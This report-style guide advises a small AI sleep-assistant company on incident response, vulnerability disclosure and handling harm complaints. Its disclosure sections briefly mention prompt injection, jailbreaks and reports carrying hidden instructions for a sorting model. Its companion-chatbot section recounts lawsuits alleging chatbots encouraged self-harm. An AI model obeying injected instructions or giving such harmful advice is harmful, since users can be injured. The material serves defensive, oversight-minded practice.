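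Contracted responders can watch for alerts overnight. Nelson and colleagues advise firms to state in the contract what contractors may do on their behalf, including whether they may switch off a service. A security contractor may know how to handle a break-in but not how to recognise bad advice about sleeping tablets. This matters because 95% of the 169 publicly reported AI incidents in In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis, presented by Brennen, were unintentional. The sleep company would have to give a contractor written rules on when to shut down the service. Prices depend on what the contractor provides, but the $300,000 for two more engineers is a sensible upper limit.

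Help from the upstream provider is the cheapest kind but covers the least. The publisher of the sleep company's original model can offer only advice or, eventually, a corrected model. The cloud host may help with an intrusion into its servers, but not with the assistant's answers. A developer that rents its model can at least ask for an emergency contact before signing. The Coalition for Secure AI makes application developers responsible for detecting incidents even when another company supplies the model.

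The sleep company would probably do best with engineers as primary responders, other staff as backup, and an automatic trigger. A five-person firm has little choice but to either limit the product outside working hours and add an automatic trigger, or pay someone else to monitor the product.

### A four-level severity scale

A severity scale lets the person on duty decide quickly whom to wake. NIST, NSA and CISA leave the scores to future work, so each firm has to write its own scale. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive and suggest ranking them by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on data and the ease of recovery. Their examples don't include injury to people, although they recommend elsewhere that incident decisions take safety into account. A firm whose AI product gives advice should rank injury first.

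This scale would suit the sleep company. The time runs from the moment an alert or message reaches the company.

| Level | What has happened | Work starts within | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone is seriously hurt or soon could be, or many people's private data is leaking | 30 minutes, at any hour | The engineer on duty may switch everything off; the incident lead decides when to restart |
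| 2 | Someone has suffered a lesser harm, or one person's data has leaked | 4 hours, at any hour | The engineer on duty may close a feature or restore an earlier version; the incident lead decides on anything further |
| 3 | The assistant gives wrong or offensive answers that are unlikely to hurt anyone | 2 working days | The head of product |
| 4 | A fault has no effect on safety or privacy | 2 weeks | The engineer who maintains that part |

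The times lengthen roughly tenfold from one level to the next, a pattern RockCyber also uses. For the top level, Google's typical response times are 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. Five minutes would be better for users, but *Manageable on call for companies without money printers* warns that a limit of 15 minutes or less requires a large rota. Users of the sleep assistant can start 2,500 conversations in half an hour, which is the main reason to also have an automatic trigger.

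Suppose a man writes at 2 a.m. that the assistant told his wife she could safely take sleeping tablets after drinking, and that she is now in intensive care. This is a level 1 incident, even though nobody has confirmed the story. The engineer on duty stops all answers about medicines or, if that isn't possible, switches off the assistant, and then phones the lead. If the husband had read the answer first and taken the tablets away, it would have been a near miss, but the company should still treat it as level 1 because the next user may not have anyone watching.

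On another evening, a user sends a screenshot in which the assistant mentions a stranger's name and divorce. One leaked conversation is level 2, so the engineer starts work within four hours and restores the previous version. The engineer then finds the same fault in 300 other conversations in the logs and raises the incident to level 1. Staff should expect such changes and start at the higher level when in doubt, since an unnecessary phone call does far less harm than a night's delay.

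A sleep researcher complains that the assistant cited a nonexistent study on blue light. The answer was harmless, so this is level 3 and can wait for the head of product. If the invented study had supported a dangerous dose, the same kind of error would have been level 1.

Without a severity scale, staff tend to prioritize reports by how upset the sender sounds. They may spend Saturday night on an angry complaint about rude answers while a polite email about a hospital admission waits until Monday.

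### Version records, logs and privacy

Without version records, engineers spend the first hours of an incident asking one another what changed recently. The records can be as simple as a shared list with a line for each change to the model, instructions, filters, data or tools. Each line gives the date, the person responsible, the reason, and the location of the previous copy, which the company will need for a rollback. The sleep company should also store its own copy of the original open-weight model, because the publisher could remove the download page.

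Logs are the record of what the product actually did. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a dozen items to record, including the time, the user's identity, the text of the question and answer, the model version, any documents the system retrieved and any tools it used. Engineers need the original answer because a model may respond differently when they ask the same question again. The smallest useful log for the sleep company would contain:

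- the time, a user code instead of a name, and a conversation number
- the full text of each message and answer
- the version of the model and its instructions
- any filter that acted and any tool the assistant used

The conversation number should also appear on the user's screen, so that a relative can quote it in a complaint. Otherwise staff may have to search 120,000 conversations for the right one. Spreading logs across several systems also makes records hard to find. In a March 2026 report on monitoring AI after release, NIST identified this as an obstacle, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication.

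Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping logs than storage. At an assumed 10 kilobytes per conversation, the sleep company would collect 1.2 gigabytes a day, and a year's logs would fit on an ordinary laptop. But in 30 days it would collect 3.6 million conversations in which people discuss their drinking, medication and moods. Theft of these logs would be a worse incident than most of those they help to solve. EU data protection law also prohibits firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and gives health data extra protection.

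The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to decide on a retention period when they design the system, and Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing the cost of storage against the chance of a prosecution, but neither specifies how long the period should be. The sleep company could reasonably start by keeping full text for 30 days, and times, version numbers and filter results for a year without the text or user codes. Thirty days is a compromise. Many complaints arrive within that time, but if a family writes after two months, the company will have deleted the conversation.

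The incident lead needs a way to stop particular conversations from being deleted as soon as a harm report arrives, and to keep them separately until the case closes. Only two or three people should be able to read the full text, and the system should record each time they do. If the company trains new models on users' conversations, it needs to track which ones it used, because deleting a log does not remove its contents from a training set.

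Some firms may store no text. This protects users from a leak, but staff have to rely on screenshots to check a complaint and cannot find other people who received the same advice. For a product that gives health advice, storing text briefly, with strict access controls, is usually safer than storing none.

### Rehearsing the plan

A rehearsal can reveal that the engineer's phone silences alerts at night, or that the off switch shuts down the website but leaves the mobile app running. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel's version is a 60-minute role-play. Google runs troubleshooting exercises called "Wheel of Misfortune", partly because engineers lose touch with how a system works when it rarely has problems, as also happens at small firms with few incidents.

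The sleep company could hold an hour-long drill each quarter, spending half on discussion and half on switching off a test copy of the assistant and restoring it. With all 14 staff present, that takes 56 working hours a year, about as much staff time as nine incidents at Google's average. A different person should play the engineer on duty each time, and the usual lead should sometimes stay out of the room so that the deputy takes over. Outsiders can also run drills to test whether the company is ready.

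The exercise should include at least one real phone call outside working hours. If the backup doesn't answer, the company can fix the problem before an incident.

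## Receiving vulnerability reports from outside researchers

Drills cover only the problems that staff think of. Outside researchers find others and have to decide whom to tell. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor fixes it, and the two agree on when to publish the details. Keeping the report private lets the vendor protect its users before attackers learn of the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to act quickly.

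### From first message to publication

Suppose a researcher changes one digit in a request to the sleep assistant's server and receives a stranger's conversation about drinking. To report this, the researcher needs a contact address. Many companies give one in security.txt, a text file kept at a standard location on a website. The file needs only a contact and an expiry date, so an engineer can write it in minutes. Without it, the researcher may message the founders on LinkedIn or give up.

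The company should then confirm that it has received the report. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance with NSA and the Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity agencies, suggests replying within about two to three business days. But under the sleep company's severity scale, work on a leak like this one must start within four hours, so messages to the security address have to reach the engineer on duty. The guidance also recommends a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally reveal it.

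Next, the engineer reproduces the flaw, ideally with two test accounts, to avoid opening another real conversation. If the attempt succeeds, the engineer searches the logs for similar earlier requests and changes the server so that it checks who is making the request. CISA advises suppliers to look for other flaws of the same class, so the engineer should also try changing a digit on the account and invoice pages. The researcher can then test the repair at no cost to the company and may find that it is incomplete.

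The company and the researcher also agree on a publication date. Researchers often first propose a delay of 45 or 90 days. A longer delay is not always safer, because an attacker may discover the flaw independently. The published notice describes the flaw and its effects, and credits the researcher if they want it. CISA objects to fixing flaws silently and to non-disclosure agreements that stop researchers from publishing. Many flaws also receive a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue that helps customers check whether they have installed the fix. Users of a hosted service like the sleep assistant have nothing to install, so the notice matters mostly to people whose conversations a stranger may have read.

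The researcher may have broken a law against hacking by opening someone else's conversation. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its reporting rules. In CISA's sample wording, the vendor treats good-faith research as authorised and "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". The agencies suggest that a vendor prohibit researchers from copying or changing data in its rules. A vendor also cannot promise that a prosecutor or another company will not take legal action.

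Fear of retaliation is an obstacle to reporting. Doublespeed, a start-up, used more than a thousand smartphones to run AI-generated social media accounts. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked*, a hacker who could take control of the phones reported the flaw on 31 October 2025 and still had access when a journalist wrote about it that December. The hacker asked to remain anonymous for fear of what the company might do.

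### Norms for software and medical devices

Two voluntary international standards cover this work. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with a vendor's contact with outsiders, mainly how it receives reports and publishes information about fixes, and ISO/IEC 30111 deals with how it investigates and repairs flaws internally. A small firm can manage with the free joint guidance. Under that guidance, a firm with few staff can have a national response team act as the contact point, assess reports and help with publication, though the firm still has to repair its own product.

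US law requires a disclosure plan for many connected medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve such a device must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. It must also list the device's software components and provide security updates, releasing those for critical flaws as soon as possible.

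The law does not exempt small companies, so a three-person start-up has to write its disclosure plan before it can sell the device. An ordinary software start-up can launch first and think about disclosure after somebody finds a flaw. The sleep company's assistant would probably fall outside the law if the company offered only general help with relaxation, but it would probably count as a medical device if the company claimed that it treats insomnia. Even then, the plan would cover security weaknesses, not bad advice that the assistant gives without an attacker's help.

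The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends a similar duty beyond medical devices. According to CISA, the act requires suppliers to maintain disclosure policies. It also sets deadlines for reporting flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### How many AI vendors accept reports

The largest count comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in security.txt files, on vendors' websites, through search engines and on platforms that host bug bounties, which pay researchers for valid reports. Ninety-six vendors (36%) had no reporting channel, not even a security email address. About a quarter of those 96 published some information about their security, so 27% of all vendors had neither a channel nor any such information. Of all 264 vendors,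 40% ran bounties, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address.

Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers find such platforms harder to reach than an app on the open internet. That may be true, but a platform that holds its customers' training data is a valuable target.

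Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI in their policies. Those that did usually accepted reports of security flaws but were much less willing to accept reports of bad behaviour by a model. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded selected types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by studying its answers | 9 | 1 |
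| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (wording that defeats a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a vendor may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed one that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. The exclusions matter more for a company like the sleep developer, whose worst failure is likely to be dangerous advice. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted vulnerability reports about such problems.

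The study is weaker evidence about small and young developers. Its sample comes from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm whose customers use the lists to choose software, so newly launched start-ups may well be missing. The sample also includes Google, Apple and Huawei. Piao and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to smaller vendors that build niche products from ready-made AI components. Nobody has measured the share of small developers without a reporting channel, but it is probably higher than 36%.

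The researchers also suggest that AI vendors lag behind because many are young companies that put growth ahead of security. They don't test this explanation, since the paper breaks down its results by type of product rather than by age or headcount. Its only finding about size is that larger companies more often run their own bounties. The explanation also rests on an uneven comparison between the 64% of AI vendors that have any reporting channel and the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that run bounties. The share of AI vendors that run bounties is 40%, but even this comparison is with some of the largest companies in the United States. The researchers published their list of vendors, so anyone could add founding dates and staff numbers and test the explanation.

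A smaller investigation by the cloud security company Wiz covered start-ups, though mostly successful ones. For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passwords and access keys accidentally published by firms on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It found them at 65% of the firms. Almost half of the messages Wiz sent to warn the companies failed to arrive or got no response. Wiz sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. It also did not publish the number of messages, so the proportion could rest on only a few dozen.

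### Why AI flaws are harder to handle

The leak of conversations was easy to confirm because the same request worked every time. Faults in a model's answers are harder to confirm because the answers vary. If a researcher finds wording that makes the sleep assistant recommend a double dose in 15% of attempts, an engineer who tries it twice has a 72% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. With 20 attempts, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 4%. The company should ask the researcher for the exact wording, the conversation number and the number of attempts, and test the wording at least 20 times. Five vendors in the study gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws.

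A model can also invent something that looks like a leak. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, July 2026) describes a report to OpenAI that other people's health and personal data seemed to be appearing in ChatGPT, and the difficulty of telling a breach from a hallucination. OpenAI's bounty programme accepted the report as top priority and paid $2,000 after it was reopened. This is the finder's own account, and OpenAI has far more staff to investigate than a start-up. The sleep company could search its logs for the name or phrase in the screenshot. But it deletes the text after 30 days, so if it trains on users' conversations, it would need to search the training data too.

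Even after the sleep company confirms the fault, it may not be able to fix it completely. It can block the wording that the researcher used, but another wording may have the same effect, and retraining the model takes time and can introduce new faults. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, describes such problems as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The company may have to settle for making the bad answer much rarer. It then needs to decide how rare is enough, and to agree with the researcher on how much to publish while the method still sometimes works.

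The fault may also lie in the original model, so the sleep company should run the same test on its stored copy. If the original fails too, every product built on it may have the same weakness. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports to the model's provider or tell researchers which AI services they depend on. Forwarding is better for a small firm, because the researcher has already helped by reporting the problem once and may not want to repeat the process with another company. The sleep company should still restrict its own product while it waits for the provider.

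### Whether AI flaws need a separate channel

The case for using the ordinary security channel is that the damage an attack does matters more than the technique. A company has to stop an attacker from reading private conversations, whether the attacker used a database command or a cleverly worded question. The vendors' policies fit this view, since vendors accept reports of AI flaws most readily when their policies define those flaws by the security rule an attacker breaks. A single channel is also easier for a small team to monitor.

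An assistant can recommend a lethal dose without breaking any security rule, so a security engineer may correctly conclude that nobody has hacked anything and close the report. Some vendors have therefore set up other ways to report such problems. Google runs a separate programme for reports of abuse. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and Cohere, exclude AI problems from their bounties but accept unpaid reports of them through a form or another address. A separate address does not determine who will act on the reports, and a small firm could easily neglect both inboxes.

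*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 others, proposes a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarises its proposals as a reporting standard, safe harbours for people who find flaws, and a central system for distributing reports. At present, many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or warn only one developer when several developers' systems have the same flaw.

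Researchers had asked for a safe harbour before this proposal. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection because leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Traditional safe harbours may not protect safety researchers if they cover only security testing. In the study of 264 vendors, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

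Shared flaws are the strongest argument for the proposal. The sleep company cannot find every other business that uses the same original model, but a central body could warn them. For its own product, the company needs one address for reports and two sets of instructions for the person who reads them, one for security flaws and one for dangerous behaviour.

### What happened at young companies

In January 2025, Wiz took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. Wiz did not know whom to contact, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. DeepSeek never replied, but it closed the database within half an hour. Wiz then published its findings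 on 29 January (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek was able to act quickly despite having no obvious reporting channel, but a less persistent finder might have given up.

Lovable, a Swedish start-up whose AI builds apps from written descriptions, did reply but took much longer to act. Many of the apps it built lacked working rules about who could read which database rows. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, reports finding the problem in 170 of 1,645 projects and telling Lovable on 21 March 2025. Lovable confirmed receipt three days later but sent no further answer. On 14 April, another engineer publicly demonstrated the same weakness, and Palmer gave Lovable 45 days before publishing.

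Ten days into that period, Lovable released a security scanner. It checked whether an app had access rules, but not whether they worked. Lovable had still made no meaningful fix, so Palmer published on 29 May, 69 days after the first report. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, which is a reason to treat the account with some care. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the public record of the flaw, records that Lovable disputes it on the grounds that customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data. Palmer had tested one site by adding a false record marked as paid, which would break the rules CISA now suggests.

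A year later, Lovable had a bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform whose staff sort vulnerability reports for other companies, but it still left a serious flaw only partly fixed. On 3 March 2026, a researcher reported that users with free accounts could read other people's projects and their conversations with the AI. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* says the company protected new projects but not existing ones, and closed a follow-up report as a duplicate. According to The Stack, the researcher showed that the same account could not open a project created in April but could still download the source code of an older one.

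On 20 April, 48 days after the first report, Lovable denied that it had suffered a mass data breach (Sifted, *Lovable denies mass data breach*, 2026). It later said that HackerOne's staff had closed reports because they thought the conversations were meant to be visible, and it apologised in part. A bounty had given researchers an official way to report vulnerabilities, but the people sorting the reports misunderstood how the product should work. Closing a report as a duplicate is also safe only if someone is still fixing the original fault.

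Orchids resembles the sleep company more closely. It was a coding start-up with fewer than ten staff that claimed a large user base and business customers, according to The National CIO Review's *Vibe Coding Platform Security Flaw Allows Zero-Click Hack*. In December 2025, the researcher Etizaz Mohsin found a way to break into its users' computers. He sent about a dozen messages by email, LinkedIn and Discord but received no answer for weeks. The team eventually replied that it had "possibly missed" the warnings because it was "overwhelmed with inbound" messages, according to a February 2026 news report, *AI coding platform's flaws allow BBC reporter to be hacked*. A dedicated address for vulnerability reports would have separated Mohsin's warning from sales enquiries and support requests.

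Some app makers respond much faster. Early in 2026, a researcher known as Harry found that Chat & Ask AI had exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, 404 Media reported. The app's maker, Codeway, fixed all its apps within hours of hearing from Harry, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages*. Codeway's problem, like DeepSeek's, was a wrong setting that it could correct at once. Lovable's flaws affected thousands of customers' projects, and changing the rules could have broken some of them, which explains part of its delay but not the missing replies.

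### A disclosure channel in a week

On Monday, the sleep company can create a security address and a security.txt file, and forward messages to the engineer on duty and the incident lead. On Tuesday, the lead can write a one-page policy that covers security flaws and dangerous advice. In it, the company asks researchers to use their own test accounts, stop once they have confirmed a flaw, and send the steps, the time and any conversation number. The company also promises a reply from a person within three business days and proposes publication after 45 days or on another agreed date.

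The outside lawyer needs the next day or two to adapt CISA's sample safe harbour. Meanwhile, an engineer sets up two test accounts and a shared list that shows who owns each report and when the researcher will next hear from the company. On Friday, a friend of the company sends a made-up report without warning the engineer on duty. If nobody notices it, the team still has time to fix the forwarding before publishing the policy. The work might take three or four days of staff time, plus the lawyer's fee.

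The sleep company should not offer money at first, but it can offer public credit. A bounty attracts skilled researchers, but it also rewards people who use AI to send hundreds of plausible reports and hope that one is valid. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. The sleep company can add payments for serious flaws when it has time to check more reports.

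Even without a bounty, 100 reports a week at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, more than half of one engineer's week. The company can reduce this by requiring a test that staff can repeat. For a claimed data leak, the researcher would supply a request that lets one test account read another's conversation. An engineer could try it on an isolated copy of the service in about two minutes, so 100 such reports would take a little over three hours. Reports without a repeatable test go to the end of the queue, unless they describe an immediate danger to someone.

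Piao and colleagues found two vendors whose policies address researchers' use of AI, including a rule that they must disclose it. Disclosure may help staff spot careless submissions, but staff should not use it to decide whether to read a report, because an AI-written report can be correct. The company can use a language model to group similar reports, but a person should close them, partly because a report could contain hidden instructions for the model that sorts it.

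Valid reports could become the larger problem. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) excerpts an article in which Melissa Hathaway warns that AI can now find exploitable flaws faster than ever and calls for faster repair to match. Six engineers who receive 20 valid reports in a week cannot fix every flaw within the week. They can first repair the flaws that expose conversations, disable any feature they cannot make safe in time, and give the researchers who reported the other flaws realistic dates for fixes. They can also run the same AI tools on their own code before each release so that fewer flaws reach the public.

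## Receiving and sorting reports of harm to users

A researcher who finds a security flaw usually looks for a security address and sends steps to reproduce the flaw. People whose relatives have been hurt rarely do either. They write to the support desk, ask for a refund, leave a one-star review or hire a lawyer. They may be frightened or angry, and they may never have seen the conversation they are complaining about. A firm that accepts harm reports only through its security disclosure channel will miss most of them.

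Many harm reports also describe a product that did what its developer built it to do. Sleep restriction, a standard treatment for insomnia, limits the time a patient spends in bed, and it makes many people drowsy in the first weeks. Suppose the sleep company's assistant recommends it to a delivery driver, who then crashes. No filter failed and the advice is standard, so an engineer who looks for a bug will find none and close the ticket. Whoever reads the report first should ask whether the product may have contributed to the injury, and check for a malfunction later.

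### What people notice and monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The study analysed hundreds of thousands of the company's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024.

The "people" who reported incidents include Microsoft's own engineers, so users reported a smaller, unknown share. Most of the incidents were also technical failures. Of the severe cases the researchers examined closely, 49.8% were slow or failing services and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as gibberish or a broken content filter, and users often discovered these.

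One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. Such a monitor would count a call that returned a dangerous sleep plan as a success. The sleep company's filter checks the content of the answers, but it can detect only the dangers its engineers thought of, and it doesn't track what the user did next.

The gap between the two kinds of service may narrow with time. Almost half of Microsoft's generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones. But a small firm cannot yet buy a reliable substitute for user reports. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes workshops where practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor incidents.

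In the generative AI services, 6.6% of reports from people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of monitors' alerts. But engineers took longer to resolve the reports from people, partly because monitors' alerts often include diagnostic details and a link to a troubleshooting guide. A small firm can narrow that difference with an in-app form that automatically attaches the conversation number and model version.

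Different people also know different things about the same event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes research on collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US database and added information to another 7% that someone else had already filed. A support worker who closes a second message about an injury as a duplicate may lose a detail missing from the first, such as the name of the drug involved.

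### How medical-device makers handle complaints

Medical device makers use a broad definition of a complaint. ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, defines it as any written, electronic or spoken communication that alleges a deficiency in matters such as a device's reliability, usability, safety or performance. A phone call alleging a problem therefore counts before anyone has checked whether the allegation is true. The Saudi regulator, SFDA, uses the same wording. The standard has been part of US device rules since 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*.

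A medical device manufacturer first records the complaint. *Control of records*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), lists the details to record for complaints the manufacturer investigates or must report: the device's name and identifiers, the date, the complainant's contact details, what happened, any corrective action and any reply. One group should have final responsibility for all complaints. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) calls it unacceptable for a system to let units interpret the procedure differently.

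That group then decides whether the firm must report the event to the authorities. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a report when information from any source reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It also requires a report of a malfunction that hurt nobody if the malfunction would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again.

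FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) makes two points that are especially relevant to AI products. First, a device can contribute to an injury through poor design, unclear labelling or a user's mistake, even if it worked as designed. The agency argues that users' mistakes often reflect problems with the design. Second, a firm becomes aware of a reportable event as soon as any employee does, so the reporting period can start when a support worker opens an email.

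A manufacturer can decide not to investigate a complaint, but it has to record why. If it has already investigated a similar complaint, it can rely on that work and record the reason. If the complainant stops replying, the manufacturer records its attempts to find out more. The earlier US rule, reproduced by FindLaw, also required the name of the person who decided against an investigation. A small firm would benefit from recording the name too, because people tend to think harder about a decision when their name is attached to it.

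The firm must also keep its reasoning on whether each event was reportable. Under eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*, it must keep these files for two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer. Makers of devices that FDA exempts from its manufacturing-practice rules must still keep complaint files, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*.

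An ordinary software support queue works differently at almost every step.

| Situation | Medical-device complaint | Typical software support ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A customer mentions a problem on the phone | Staff record it as a complaint | Staff may solve it without a record |
| The product worked as designed | Staff still ask whether it contributed to harm | Staff usually close the ticket |
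| The sender stops replying | Staff record their attempts to learn more | The software may close the ticket after a few days |
| Nobody investigates | Someone writes down the reason | Nobody has to give a reason |

A small AI firm outside device law can keep its support queue for routine requests such as lost passwords, where written evaluations would waste time, and apply the device procedure only to messages that may describe harm. The items on the US list, plus the model version and conversation number, fit on one page. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* presents a more detailed template, a draft international standard with 36 items for AI incident reports. The standard is meant for organisations of any size and is due in October 2027.

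### What reports on AI devices leave out

Even where the law requires manufacturers to report harm, there are few reports about AI products. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched FDA's public database for reports on 823 AI devices. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app.

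Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure does not fit their breakdown by product code, FDA's label for a type of device. The two largest codes account for 63% of the reports and the four largest for 82%, so four devices could hardly account for 98%. The reports are still heavily concentrated. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a separate study, found reports for only 36 of 691 devices.

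Under-reporting probably explains part of why the other 655 devices have no reports, though some may be safe or hardly used. People often fail to connect an injury with a device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where nobody does, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*. As Babic and colleagues point out, a doctor who finds an AI tool useless may ignore it, and the manufacturer then never learns of the problem.

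The reports that do arrive are often incomplete. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with about 22% for devices in general. In 73%, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional. In one case, DarioHealth noted that the user had refused to help its staff troubleshoot. Details are easiest to get in the first conversation with an upset customer, so support staff need a short list of questions.

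The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. DarioHealth's monitor had 275 reports, but some involved user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. Two reports were of deaths, neither of which had a known connection with the device. The company may have reported more diligently than others, and because it sells directly to the public, its customers know whom to contact. A system for remotely monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts, a fault that could kill someone if it happened again.

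Some faults show up only when reports are counted together. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, but only 30 have it. No single patient's result can show that the device is wrong, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. Similarly, one user who feels tired after a week on a sleep plan may just have had a bad week, but 40 such complaints after an update deserve an investigation. The sleep company therefore needs to count complaints by model version every month.

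The record is this sparse even though a manufacturer that fails to report can face fines or prosecution. A small AI developer with no complaints on file should first suspect that complaints are not reaching it. The sleep company can test each route a customer might use by sending a made-up report, as it did with its security address.

### Character.AI and other companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and some users talk to them for hours a day. Character.AI, founded in 2021, became one of the most popular. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that he had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. If so, the first warning was in the conversations on the company's servers, where his family could not see it.

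Character.AI announced changes the same week, including a message that directs users to a crisis line when they mention suicide. In December 2024, after two families in Texas also sued, it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. It introduced activity reports for parents in March 2025. In November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company may have planned some of these changes before the lawsuits, so the timing does not prove that the families forced them.

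No court has decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Character.AI later settled with the families, and the cases were dismissed in October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court records. As of 25 October, Moen had found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Because the cases never went to trial, no court established when the company's staff first learned of the danger or how they responded.

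Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, and that case has not produced a ruling either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state claims that the company marketed the product as safe for young users while exposing minors to sexual content and material about self-harm. The state also claims that chatbots calling themselves therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice.

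A less redacted version of the complaint became public in October. According to Oberoi (2026) in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, the complaint alleges that chatbots encouraged users to starve themselves in conversations from 2025. If the allegation is accurate, the harm continued after the company's first safety changes. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, but this is weak evidence about how the chatbots behaved in 2025, because the company has since added more safeguards and a chatbot's answers vary.

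Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing the lawsuits and struggling to earn enough revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually keep enforcing its consumer protection laws. Kentucky's case may therefore continue, though the state would find it harder to collect a penalty.

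Other companion apps had received warnings earlier. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited, among other reasons, app-store reviews in which users complained of sexually inappropriate messages. The company's staff could have read the same reviews. A month later, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on Chai, an app from a small start-up. His widow blamed the chatbot. Chai then added a message offering help when a conversation turned to suicide.

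### Duties to accept and act on user reports

Few laws require an AI developer to give users a way to report harm. When Wei and Heim reviewed the rules in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's regulation of August 2023 requires providers to create a channel for users' complaints, whereas the EU's mandate requires them to notify regulators.

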